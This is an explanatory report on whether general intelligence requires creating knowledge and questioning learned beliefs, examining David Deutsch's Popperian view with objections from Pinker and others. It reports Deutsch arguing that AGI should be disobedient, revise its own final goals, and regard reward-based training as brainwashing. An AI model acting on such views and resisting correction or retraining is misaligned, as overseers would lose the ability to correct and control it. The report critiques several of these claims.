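# Does general intelligence require creating knowledge and questioning what one has learned?

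## What the question asks and the terms it depends on

General intelligence is the capacity to handle a wide and open range of cognitive problems, in contrast to a narrow skill like a chess program's. Human beings are the usual example, and a machine with the same capacity is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nearly everyone who uses these terms takes breadth to be part of their meaning, but people disagree about whether breadth is enough. Some philosophers and scientists hold that a general intelligence must also be able to create new knowledge or to question what it has learned, while others require neither.

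Suppose a system performs every cognitive task that people now do, such as keeping accounts, reading X-rays, translating contracts and teaching algebra, each about as well as a competent adult. But it has never had a new idea, and it cannot doubt what its trainers taught it. Is it generally intelligent?

The answer depends on how general intelligence is defined. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term AGI among computer scientists. They described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, according to *Position*, a paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) on measuring progress toward AGI. The system seems to qualify. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, builds on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, and reserves the term for systems capable of "unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge",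 roughly knowledge of why things happen. The system does not meet this definition.

The dispute is older than the term. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed things that sceptics thought no machine would ever do, including "be the subject of its own thought" and "do something really new". In reply to the second, he asked who can be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

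The **knowledge-creation condition** is the claim that a general intelligence must be able to create new knowledge. The **self-questioning condition** is the claim that it must be able to examine and revise what it has learned, including its basic assumptions. A **minimal definition** requires neither ability and defines general intelligence by the breadth and level of performance or learning.

Both conditions concern what a system can do. The system in the example has never had a new idea, but it might still be able to have one. For the example to bear on the knowledge-creation condition, we have to suppose that the system could not have a new idea, however long it ran and whatever problem it met.

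### What it takes for a condition to be necessary

B is a necessary condition for A when nothing can be A without being B. Having four sides is necessary for being a square, but it is not sufficient, because many four-sided figures are not squares. Being a square is sufficient for having four sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* similarly explains that if being an elephant guarantees having a trunk, then having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant.

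Write G(x) for "x is a general intelligence" and K(x) for "x can create new knowledge". The knowledge-creation condition is then:

*For every x, if G(x), then K(x).*

In standard logic this is equivalent to "if not K(x), then not G(x)", which is the form people use when they rule a machine out. It does not imply the converse, "if K(x), then G(x)". Thomas, for instance, grants that natural selection creates knowledge, the survival know-how that DNA carries, but denies that it is intelligent. Tests for AGI show a similar asymmetry. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for judging whether a system is an AGI, including understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues comment that failing some of the five may show that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them all would show that it is one.

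Something can be typical evidence of a thing without being necessary for it, though the two are easy to confuse. In another example from the encyclopedia, Lambert is good at predicting which seminars will be good, so Lambert's presence is a reason to think a seminar is good, but good seminars can take place without Lambert. Similarly, a stream of new theories might be excellent evidence of general intelligence, but that would leave open whether a general intelligence could exist that never produced any.

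A trait might also be needed only as a practical means of reaching general intelligence. Morris and colleagues allow that a system may need a body to learn enough about the world, which would make embodiment critical to some routes to AGI, but they don't make it a prerequisite for *being* an AGI. Someone could argue the same about self-questioning. Engineers may have to build it in to get broad competence, but a system that gained that competence another way would still count as an AGI.

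### Counterexamples and definitions

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. If a single general intelligence cannot create knowledge, then general intelligence does not require creating knowledge. The counterexample need not actually exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes definitions that have no actual counterexamples from those that have no possible ones, and a claim about what general intelligence requires covers possible systems as well as actual ones. An imagined system can therefore count against such a claim, provided that the system is possible and generally intelligent. Most of the disagreement is about whether imagined systems meet those two conditions.

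A recent dispute about creativity illustrates this. Many theorists had held that creativity requires intentional agency, meaning an agent who intends to do something. Then people began calling the output of generative AI creative. According to *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026), some theorists kept this requirement and called the machine cases "pseudo-creativity", while others held that the definition could accommodate the machines, with revision if necessary. *Creativity Reconsidered* itself treats creativity as an ability. It argues that apparent intentions are important evidence of this ability, especially in humans, but not necessary for attributing it, which would mean that the theorists had mistaken evidence of creativity for a requirement.

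Writing a necessity claim into a definition also protects it from every counterexample. If someone defines "raimex" as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being (the encyclopedia's example), then raimexes are certainly rational, but we have learned nothing about any actual creature. Thomas acknowledges that the paper's definitions are "proposed conventions" rather than empirical claims. Under those conventions, the system that keeps accounts and reads X-rays is not an AGI, however competent it becomes at such tasks. If we instead define general intelligence as performance on a list of tasks that leaves out discovery and doubt, the same system is an AGI by definition.

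People can sensibly argue about which definition to adopt. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called a definition an "explication" if it respects the central uses of a term and stipulates the rest. For example, set theory defines the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This has odd side effects unrelated to the ordinary idea of a pair, but it preserves what mathematicians need, which is that two pairs are identical exactly when their first members match and their second members match. A definition of general intelligence can also be judged by whether it preserves what people need the term for. That won't always yield one answer, because they need it for several things. Morris and colleagues mention research goals, forecasts of progress and risk assessment, and a definition that suits one of these may suit another badly.

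### New to whom, and new in what way

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden draws the standard distinction between two senses of "new". She calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (for "historical") if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden would call her remark creative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first, as long as nobody had supplied her with the parts of it. This report uses the plainer terms **new to the learner** for the first sense and **new to the world** for the second. Whatever is new to the world is also new to the learner who first thinks of it, but not the other way round.

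The choice between them changes what the opening example describes. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes ideas new to the learner as common, since anyone who makes a witty remark or sings a new song to a sleepy baby has them. If those count as new ideas, the example comes close to contradicting itself, because a system that did every cognitive task people do would also have to make witty remarks sometimes. If only ideas new to the world count, the example is consistent, provided that the tasks are the ones most people do and exclude original research.

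Boden also distinguishes three ways in which new ideas arise.

- **Combining** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- **Exploring** finds unvisited places within an accepted style of thought, which Boden calls a conceptual space. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move was startling, and entirely within the rules.
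- **Transforming** alters or drops one of the rules that define the space, so that ideas become possible which were not possible before. If organic molecules are all open strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was one, and so opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry.

*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns Boden's scheme into search procedures for language models. In its version, combining changes the source from which a solution is built, exploring changes the candidate solution but keeps the rules fixed, and transforming changes the rules for which solutions are allowed.

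Boden concedes that the border between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something the old rules forbade, so someone has to judge whether it is a tweak or a transformation. She suggests counting tweaks as exploration. Some critics go further and say that transformation is only exploration at a higher level, in a space of possible rules. Boden replies that only transforming changes any of a space's initial rules.

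How an idea arises is separate from whether anyone has had it before. Shakespeare's line about sleep came from combining ideas and was, as far as Boden knows, new to the world. A student who had never heard of non-Euclidean geometry and worked it out alone would have transformed a conceptual space, even though others had already had the idea.

Boden's scheme does not quite fit the present question in one respect. On the common account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, a creative product must be valuable as well as new, and it can be valuable in many ways. A new idea counts toward the knowledge-creation condition only if it is also knowledge, and what that requires is disputed. The girl's remark about sleep is a fine image, for example, but an image can be good without explaining how sleep works.

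### Four grades of self-questioning

"Questioning what one has learned" covers acts of very different depth. An astronomer, for example, might have learned the old system, in which the planets circle a motionless earth. In this system, Mars moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels round the earth on a larger one.

1. **Correcting an error.** Mars turns up two degrees from where the astronomer predicted. She checks the working, finds a slip in the addition and fixes it. Everything she believes about Mars stays as it was.
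2. **Giving up a belief.** The arithmetic is now right and Mars is still in the wrong place. After months of observation she concludes that the size her teacher gave for the epicycle is false, and adopts another.
3. **Revising a framework.** She stops treating the earth as the fixed centre and lets it move round the sun. This changes more than a value in a table. The old question about the size of the epicycle loses its point, because the epicycle was largely a reflection of the earth's own motion.
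4. **Revising goals or standards.** Until now she has counted a theory as good if it put the planets in the right places. She comes to think that astronomy should also explain what moves them, as Johannes Kepler did. Some theories that used to be successes no longer are.

Thomas makes related distinctions for machines. A system may correct errors within a fixed hypothesis space (the set of all hypotheses it can represent), change the space itself, or use what it has learned to create, modify and delete its own objectives. Turing's reply to sceptics about self-directed thought was more modest. He expected machines to observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their own programs to achieve some purpose more effectively, but the purpose in his description stays fixed.

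A framework can change while the standards for judging it stay the same. In a comment on Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the AI researcher Alan Bundy illustrated this with rugby. Teams look for new tactics within the rules, while the sport's governing board changes the rules to serve further aims, such as keeping the game safe and attractive to watch. The board could rewrite the rules every season without reconsidering those aims. Bundy added that when a computer changes its own rules, a human programmer has usually set the considerations that guide the change.

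How much an AI system questions what it has learned depends on whether the researchers count as part of the system. The abstract of ECCV's 2026 panel *Can AI Build New Knowledge?* describes AI progress as a loop in which researchers train a model, inspect its failures, redesign the data or the architecture, and train it again. The models improve, but much of the diagnosis and redesign happens outside them. A system that includes the researchers regularly revises its frameworks, but this history shows much less revision by the model alone.

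### Weak and strong readings

Put together, the two scales give each condition a weak reading and two strong ones.

| Condition | Reading | A general intelligence must be able to... | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-creation | Weak | gain knowledge new to the learner, if only by combining or exploring | A pupil works out unaided a proof that is already in the textbooks |
| Knowledge-creation | Strong (new to the world) | gain knowledge that nobody had before | Harvey describes the heart as a pump |
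| Knowledge-creation | Strong (transforming) | change the rules that fix which ideas are possible | Kekulé makes benzene a ring |
| Self-questioning | Weak | correct errors and give up particular beliefs | The astronomer fixes her sum, then drops the taught size of the epicycle |
| Self-questioning | Strong (framework) | revise the concepts and assumptions within which it holds its beliefs | The astronomer lets the earth move |
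| Self-questioning | Strong (standards) | revise its own goals, or its standards for a good answer | The astronomer starts to demand causes |

The two conditions are most alike in the cases of transforming and framework revision, and Kekulé's ring is an example of both. They still differ, because an astronomer who reads Copernicus and accepts his system has revised a framework she had learned without creating the new one.

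The strong readings rule out more candidates, so they are easier to refute. Anything that can gain knowledge new to the world can also gain knowledge new to itself, so a general intelligence that lacked the weak ability would lack the strong one too and would refute both readings. One that had only the weak ability would refute only the strong reading. Without a further premise, therefore, an argument that every general intelligence must be able to learn something new to itself does not support the claim that it must be able to discover something new to the world.

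## The view that general intelligence is the creation of explanations

The best-known case for the knowledge-creation condition comes from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation. In his view, people differ from everything else that we know of because they can create explanations, and a machine that couldn't do this would not be a general intelligence, however many tasks it performed. He made this case in the book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in the essays *Creative Blocks* and *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He wrote *Creative Blocks* for the magazine Aeon, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) published a shorter version.

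### Conjecture, criticism and good explanations

Deutsch takes his account of knowledge from Karl Popper, who thought that knowledge grows by **conjecture and criticism**. Popper drew the process as a cycle:

*problem → tentative theory → error elimination → new problem*

Someone meets a problem, such as a clash between what they expected and what happened. They guess at a solution, then look for mistakes in it by argument, experiment or comparison with rival guesses. Whatever survives usually raises a new problem, and the cycle starts again. Observation serves mainly to expose errors in the guesses and never supplies the theory. Deutsch quotes Popper on this point in *Creative Blocks*: "There is no such thing as instruction from without."

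A bad guess can survive testing, so Deutsch also requires a good explanation to be **hard to vary**, meaning that each detail helps explain the phenomenon and changing one would spoil the explanation. His main example in *The Beginning of Infinity* is the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades abducts Persephone to the underworld and releases her on condition that she return every year. While she is away, her mother, the goddess Demeter, grieves and the earth turns cold. The myth is easy to vary because a storyteller could replace Persephone and her abduction with a war between the gods of spring and the gods of cold, and account for winter just as well.

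The myth is even testable. If Demeter's grief cools the earth, winter should come everywhere at once, but Australia is warm when Greece is cold. A Greek who heard about Australia could easily have repaired the story, say by having Demeter drive the warmth away from her own half of the world. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit, so for half the year the northern hemisphere leans toward the sun while the southern hemisphere leans away. The sun's rays then strike the northern hemisphere more steeply and heat each patch of ground more. If both hemispheres had turned out to have summer together, no small change could have saved this explanation.

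Deutsch also values *reach*, the power of an explanation to solve problems that nobody had in mind when proposing it. The tilt of the Earth's axis, for example, explains the seasons, but it also explains why the summer sun shines at midnight near the poles. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) criticises game-playing machines for having little reach. One DeepMind system played several Atari games better than people do, but it failed at Breakout once someone moved the paddle 3% higher. The paper concludes that the system had no grasp of basic physics.

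### The argument from ordinary learning

Deutsch thinks that everybody creates explanations, starting in infancy, and his argument for the knowledge-creation condition depends on this. Most people would say instead that scientists create explanations and the rest of us learn them.

His example in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* is a prehistoric person watching an elder who cuts a groove in some wood, gathers dry kindling and puts it in the groove. To imitate this, the watcher has to work out what each action is for. Apes can copy some behaviour without understanding it, but only behaviour of very limited complexity. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

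1. People learn language and other complex behaviour by guessing what others mean and what they are trying to do.
2. What people observe does not contain these guesses, because the same sounds and movements fit many different meanings and purposes.
3. Bayesian updating, the standard method of adjusting beliefs to evidence, only chooses among guesses that someone has already made.
4. So learners must create the guesses themselves and then criticise them, since most first guesses are wrong. Ordinary learning therefore already creates explanatory knowledge.
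5. Science and every other kind of innovation create knowledge by this same process.
6. Any thinking thing, biological or artificial, must create explanatory knowledge in fundamentally the same way.
7. So anything with the kind of intelligence that people have must be able to create explanatory knowledge.

The third step is the most technical. A learner who has hypotheses *h₁* to *hₙ* and receives evidence *e* updates by Bayes' rule:

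*P(hᵢ | e) = P(e | hᵢ) P(hᵢ) / [P(e | h₁) P(h₁) + … + P(e | hₙ) P(hₙ)]*

Every term on the right side of the rule belongs to a hypothesis already on the list. Suppose the watcher can think of only two purposes for the groove, decorating the wood and splitting it, and gives each a probability of 1/2. Then the elder fills the groove with kindling, which is unlikely in either case, say 2% if he is decorating and 1% if he is splitting. The rule now gives decoration 2/3 and splitting 1/3. The arithmetic is correct, but the watcher has become more confident of a wrong answer and is no closer to realizing that the groove is for making fire.

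*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains two possible replies. One follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who recommended reserving some probability for "other hypotheses". This could alert the watcher that something is missing, but wouldn't identify what. The other is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers all possible hypotheses and weighs them by simplicity and by fit with the data. With this method, nobody has to invent the idea of fire, because it is on the list of hypotheses from the start. Whether any real learner could have such a list is also disputed, and Thomas has formalised Deutsch's side of that dispute.

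Deutsch defends the second step with a calendar example. He had seen years begin with "19" thousands of times in a row, but wasn't surprised when they began with "20" instead. Repetition alone would have taught him to expect "19" forever. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that this example assumes a very naive kind of statistical learning. People learn from an enormous body of experience, including arithmetic lessons, and the commenter argued that a statistical method with the same experience would also expect the year 2000. This is a good objection to the example, but a weaker one to the second step itself. Many rules fit any finite record, however long, so a learner needs something besides the record to prefer one of them, though perhaps much less than Deutsch has in mind.

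### From the learner to the world

Even if the first four steps are right, they establish only that people create knowledge new to the learner. A two-year-old who works out what "tomorrow" means has discovered something that everyone around her already knew. Deutsch extends the argument to scientific discovery in the fifth step, where he claims that the process is the same. But the same process can have results that differ hugely in difficulty. People have walked to the South Pole, but it doesn't follow that anyone who can walk to the corner shop could do it too.

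In Deutsch's own account of prehistory, people were creative but almost never innovated. He thinks evolution favoured creativity because people needed it to copy a complex culture accurately, and he rejects the usual idea that it evolved because innovation was useful. If it had, he argues, rapid progress would have begun as soon as there were thinkers, but hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis followed. In his account, the culture suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that adults became psychologically unable to deviate from it. He writes that people had been "reduced to AIs" by the time they grew up, and that in a typical generation no one invented anything.

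As children, these people created knowledge that was new to them, but they then added nothing to what the world knew. Whether they were general intelligences depends on whether potential or working ability counts. Deutsch calls them "barely people" but also says that at some point they became fully human in their mental potential, while their lives stayed much the same. If potential counts, a mind is judged by what it could have done with a better upbringing, and a critic can ask why a machine shouldn't be judged by what it could have done with better training. If only working ability counts, a sufficiently oppressive childhood can destroy a person's general intelligence. Deutsch seems to favour potential, because he thinks that anything able to explain at all can in principle explain anything.

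### From people to every mind

The sixth step is about all possible minds, and Deutsch rests it on Popper's argument that no finite set of observations entails a general theory. That argument is about logic, so it would apply whoever makes the observations. Generalising from human beings would be weak, since they are the only case that Deutsch accepts.

It follows that every learner must somehow go beyond its data. It might do so with inborn expectations, a built-in preference for simple rules, or billions of small numerical adjustments. Deutsch needs either another premise or a very loose sense of "guess" and "criticise" to conclude that it must guess at explanations and criticise them. If those words cover numerical adjustment, ordinary machine learning already counts as guessing and criticising, and the condition no longer excludes the systems he wants to exclude.

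In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar difficulty. A cat climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle to open the door, without having seen any other cat do this. Patel called this a classic cycle of conjecture and refutation, and so at least a bounded form of creativity. Deutsch replied that a wolf chasing a rabbit also meets a pattern of trees that no wolf has seen before, and copes because its genes contain a very sophisticated program. Another wolf in the same circumstances, he said, would do the same thing. He added that animals can't tell a story, which is the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

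That is a fair thing to say about wolves, but it creates a problem for Deutsch. If an inherited program can deal with circumstances no ancestor met, someone can say the same about a baby learning to talk. The psychologist Steven Pinker discussed language with Deutsch in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker thinks that small children already have concepts of an agent, an object and a living thing, and that they need these to learn language in the human way. He also thinks they form explanations of why the people around them are making noises, so he agrees with Deutsch about children. But how much their learning depends on what is inborn is an empirical question that Popper's logic can't settle.

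### Language models and the first premise

In 2019 Deutsch wrote that no existing AI could imitate novel complex behaviour as our ancestors did. Since then, large language models have learned to converse through statistical training. In the basic procedure, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable, repeating this over vast amounts of text. Nobody tells the model what speakers intend. If learning a language requires successful guesses about other people's purposes, how did the models learn one?

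The models may have learned language without guessing at explanations, in which case the first premise is false of learners in general. Or training may have led them to form something like explanations. Then the premise could still be true, but the models would be much more like people than Deutsch allows. Deutsch instead says that the models have not learned language in the sense that matters, because they understand nothing.

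David Deutsch discussed ChatGPT with the investor Naval Ravikant and the science writer Brett Hall in Ravikant's *The Deutsch Files I*, recorded when GPT-4 was the current model. He conceded, "I thought it would be decades before we had a chatbot that good," and said he used ChatGPT many times a day and found it incredibly useful. But he said his view of AGI was fundamentally unchanged, and that he saw no creativity in the system.

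Part of Deutsch's evidence was an image he had asked ChatGPT to make of Socrates sitting with his friends, among them the young Plato, a wrestler. ChatGPT drew Plato with a bare, muscular chest, and after three or four more prompts Deutsch still couldn't get it to add clothes. He said even the worst human artist would understand an instruction to change one thing to another. He made the same complaint about arithmetic. ChatGPT would give an encyclopedia's definition of multiplication and then fail to multiply, like a student who gets a feel for maths tests by practising but never learns any maths.

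These failures occurred in one generation of models, so they are poor evidence about what statistical training can ever produce. Deutsch's surprise seems more informative. Anyone who thinks that conversation depends on understanding should expect good chatbots to arrive late or to have understanding. They arrived early, so either conversation of that quality needs less understanding than Deutsch had supposed, or the models had more of it than he thought.

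Pinker has better evidence that people and models learn differently. In Walker's dialogue, he says that a child needs only three years to learn to speak, while GPT-4 would need the equivalent of 30,000 years, because children use what they can tell about a speaker's intentions and the model has only patterns in text. This supports the first premise as a claim about human beings but weakens it as a claim about every possible learner, since there now appear to be two ways to learn fluent conversation.

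Deutsch could reply that the models trained on text by people who had already created the explanations, so they may have absorbed the results of conjecture without doing any. This would explain why they talk so well, and conjecture would still be the source of the knowledge in what they say. But it would also mean that a system can learn to converse without making the conjectures itself. That conflicts with the argument from ordinary learning, which was meant to show that learning and creating are one process.

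### The same reach for all explainers

Deutsch bases his belief that explaining is all or nothing on the universality of computation. Any general-purpose computer can emulate any other if it has enough time and memory. The brain is such a computer, so, as Deutsch puts it, human brains can think anything that AGIs can, apart from limits of speed and memory that technology could remove. He concludes that there can't be a superintelligence whose thoughts are as far beyond us as ours are beyond insects.

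If this is right, there is no gap between the two-year-old and the physicist, because both have the same reach. But the theorem about computers concerns what hardware can run. Deutsch told Pinker that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, but the washing machine can't explain the seasons because it lacks the program. He also told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone transferred the program into it neuron by neuron. So people share universal hardware with apes and washing machines. Deutsch needs the further claim that any program able to explain some things can, by its own efforts, come to explain everything that can be explained. That is a claim about software, and nothing in the theory of computation implies it.

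His argument for it is that the alternatives are bad explanations. Someone who says that a certain concept will always be beyond us should explain why, and "maybe we aren't clever enough" could be said equally of anything. This demand is reasonable, but it puts the burden of proof on the other side and leaves open whether they can meet it.

*Creative Blocks* ends with a related claim. Deutsch thinks a single idea may stand between us and AGI, because humans can explain and apes can't, even though their DNA differs very little. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that if intelligence requires A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees have the first three, then we differ from them only in D, but D would be useless without the others.

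Patel asked whether universality holds for all people. He said that about 21 to 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national adult literacy survey, and that people at this level can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, a difficulty so common must lie in software, meaning ideas, culture and what someone wants enough to work for. Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

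Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins adopted by different families correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that hardware is responsible. Deutsch replied that the cause might be some unmeasured factor, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. The adults might be responding, without knowing it, to a trait that researchers haven't identified.

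The twin figures don't refute Deutsch. As Pinker explains in Walker's dialogue, heritability measures differences within a sample of people and has no meaning for a single person. A high correlation is compatible with everyone eventually being able to understand quantum computing, and also with many people never being able to. But Deutsch's reply is a bad explanation by his own criterion, because an unknown treatment that responds to an unknown trait is about as easy to vary as a story about Demeter. His confidence about the people who can't add up a deposit slip comes from universality, and so from the missing claim about software, rather than from evidence about them.

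### Choosing goals and disobeying

A chess program searches for checkmate in a tree of possible moves that is far too large to search completely. According to Deutsch, every improvement in such programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to promising branches. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but in the middle of a game it might choose the most interesting continuation over the winning one, or invent a new game. The chess program can't consider these options, because its designers made it good at chess by excluding them.

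Deutsch borrows a joke from introductions to computing that calls the computer a TOM, a Totally Obedient Moron. He says AGI research should aim for a DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". So he thinks general intelligence requires self-questioning as well as knowledge creation, and he accepts the strong reading of self-questioning, on which a general intelligence must be able to revise its own goals. He thinks this ability comes with creativity.

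Disobedience in Deutsch's sense is more than failing to follow instructions. When Hall joked that ChatGPT was being disobedient over the picture of Plato, Deutsch answered, "If only." He had ordered ChatGPT to disobey him, and he told Ravikant and Hall that it tried to comply but didn't understand what he was asking for.

Pinker objected that goals are separate from intelligence, an idea he traced to the philosopher David Hume. A machine might compose melodies or search for cures without wanting freedom, unless someone had given it that wish. Deutsch answered with an example. Suppose that in 1900 people had built a machine to work out how to generate as much electricity as anyone wanted by 2000, and had limited it to the kinds of knowledge that seemed relevant. They would not have thought of the properties of the uranium atom, and a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have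 invented nuclear power.

Pinker accepted that the machine would need no constraints on knowledge, but asked, "why would it need no constraints on goals?" Deutsch answered that it would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and would need values to do so. If it couldn't change those values, he argued, it would eventually reach a dead end.

The example supports Deutsch's conclusion for intermediate goals. A machine whose goal is to get electricity has to be free to abandon steam engines and take up atomic physics, but it doesn't follow that it must be free to abandon the goal itself. A mother could spend thirty years looking for a cure for her child's illness, and change her methods and her whole understanding of the disease, without ever reconsidering whether she wanted the cure. Deutsch extends his conclusion to final goals by claiming that objectives are ideas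 like any others, created and improved during the search. Pinker rejects this claim for final goals.

Deutsch also gave a shorter answer when Pinker first described a powerful machine that serves us contentedly for ever: "I wouldn't call it general." He can use the word that way, but then Pinker's machine fails to be a counterexample only because the definition excludes it. Someone who uses "general" to mean having a wide range of abilities has no reason to change their mind.

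### Persons with rights

Since Deutsch thinks that creating explanations is what makes someone a person, he concludes that every AGI would be a person. In *Creative Blocks* he writes that a program that lacked even one of the cognitive abilities characteristic of people would by definition not be an AGI. He thinks it would be racist to deny an AGI personhood because it runs on silicon, and that taking away its computer might be murder, or at least false imprisonment. He leaves open whether a thousand copies of an AGI would have one vote or a thousand. He considers training an AGI by reward and punishment to be brainwashing, and he told Pinker that the most plausible AI catastrophe is a slave revolt.

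Pinker doubted that a generally intelligent system must be able to suffer. He thought it might solve problems of every kind with "no one home". Deutsch answered that feelings must be computation, because computation is all a brain does. He argued that if surgeons replaced a patient's neurons with silicon chips one at a time, the patient wouldn't notice. Pinker replied that an *observer* wouldn't notice, but that for the patient it might be like falling asleep.

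The knowledge-creation condition doesn't depend on which side of that argument is right, since someone could hold that every general intelligence creates explanations and that some of them feel nothing. But the moral claims help explain why Deutsch defines general intelligence as he does. He wants the term to pick out the beings it would be wrong to own. An economist who wants to know which jobs machines will take over may need a different definition, but that one would be a poor guide to who should vote.

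### Whether anything could refute the account

An ordinary program has a specification, which defines which outputs are correct for a given input. Deutsch thinks nobody can write a specification for an AGI. In a passage from the full *Creative Blocks*, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, he imagines asking programmers for a program that produces new explanations of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. Giving them a list of acceptable answers wouldn't work, because you would have to create those explanations yourself first, and none of them would then be new.

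A commenter pointed out that a specification can include a way to check answers, for instance against the astronomical data, without listing them. This seems right. Such a check would not distinguish a hard-to-vary explanation from a formula that fits the data by luck, and Deutsch would insist on the difference. But it would still count as a test because it would catch some failures, even if people had to judge the rest.

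In *The Deutsch Files I*, he goes further and says that creativity, knowledge and explanation are impossible to define. He argues that a definition would give you a formal system, and anything that met the definition could never get outside that system. His example is that a system with only the basic axioms of arithmetic could never produce Gödel's theorem, which shows that such axioms leave some arithmetical statements undecided.

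There are two problems with this. The first is with the example. Mathematicians can write Gödel's result as a statement of arithmetic ("if these axioms are consistent, they do not prove this particular sentence") and derive it from the standard axioms, but if those axioms are consistent, they can't prove the sentence itself. The second problem is that defining an ability is different from giving a procedure for exercising it or a test for detecting it. "Programs that eventually stop" is an exact definition, but Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it meets that definition. So creativity might have a definition even if no mechanical test for it is possible.

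The lack of a test raises the question of whether the account can be wrong. When Patel asked what could falsify a related claim, that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said that it was a philosophical theory which no experiment could refute. For a follower of Popper this is acceptable, because people can still criticise a philosophical theory by argument. The risk is that if no output could ever show creativity, a defender can dismiss each new machine achievement. Deutsch and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appeared to agree on a test in September 2025, when they discussed a model that solves quantum gravity and explains its reasoning, as Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* reports. Yet in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says that we know people are general intelligences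 "by telling their story", which is mainly about choosing motivations.

Elsewhere Deutsch has made claims that could be proved wrong. He told Patel that an AGI could have the idea that a smartphone would be good to have, and that no lesser AI could. In the conversation with Ravikant and Hall, while arguing that language models never learn what multiplication is, he said, "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong." The conjecture, from 1859, puts a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. He expected that the models would not prove it "or anything like it".

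On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. Deutsch was therefore wrong by the condition he had set himself.

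He could point out that "they" had help. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, but that he steered the work himself, starting with an easier setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. His account affects who deserves the credit, but it gives less support to the view that the models have no grasp of mathematics at all, because a suggestion that turns out to be crucial looks very much like a good conjecture.

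Deutsch could also say that a proof is not an explanation. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and as Romero (2026) observes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, we now know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight and understanding. The distinction between knowing *that* something is true and knowing *why* is central to Deutsch's view, so he wouldn't be inventing it to escape the result. But the condition he stated required only a proof.

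In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a different retreat by a colleague, who told him within a week of the news that AI was still incapable of genuine creativity because no AI had independently come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. The charge wouldn't be entirely fair to Deutsch, who was already writing in 2019 that a general intelligence creates its own objectives. But Deutsch would need to say what the proof has changed in his view of language models, because if it has changed nothing, that view has become easy to vary.

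## The view that a general intelligence must be able to question what it has learned

Deutsch treats the questioning of goals as part of creativity, so his case for it depends on his theory of creativity. Another argument for the self-questioning condition doesn't depend on that theory. It starts from the premise, which nearly everyone accepts, that general intelligence includes broad competence, and concludes that a system can't be broad enough unless it can question what it has learned.

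### The argument from error

For most of the twentieth century, medical schools taught that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and that no bacteria could live in the acid. When pathologists saw bacteria in stomach tissue, they usually blamed contamination. In the early 1980s two doctors in Australia, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, argued that a bacterium lived in the stomach and caused most ulcers. They were right, and a course of antibiotics now cures a disease that people used to live with for decades.

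Imagine a machine that learned everything in the medical textbooks of 1975 and can't examine any of it. It would handle broken bones and diabetes well. But it would go on prescribing antacids for ulcers, and more tissue samples wouldn't help, because it would class every bacterium in them as contamination. The general argument runs:

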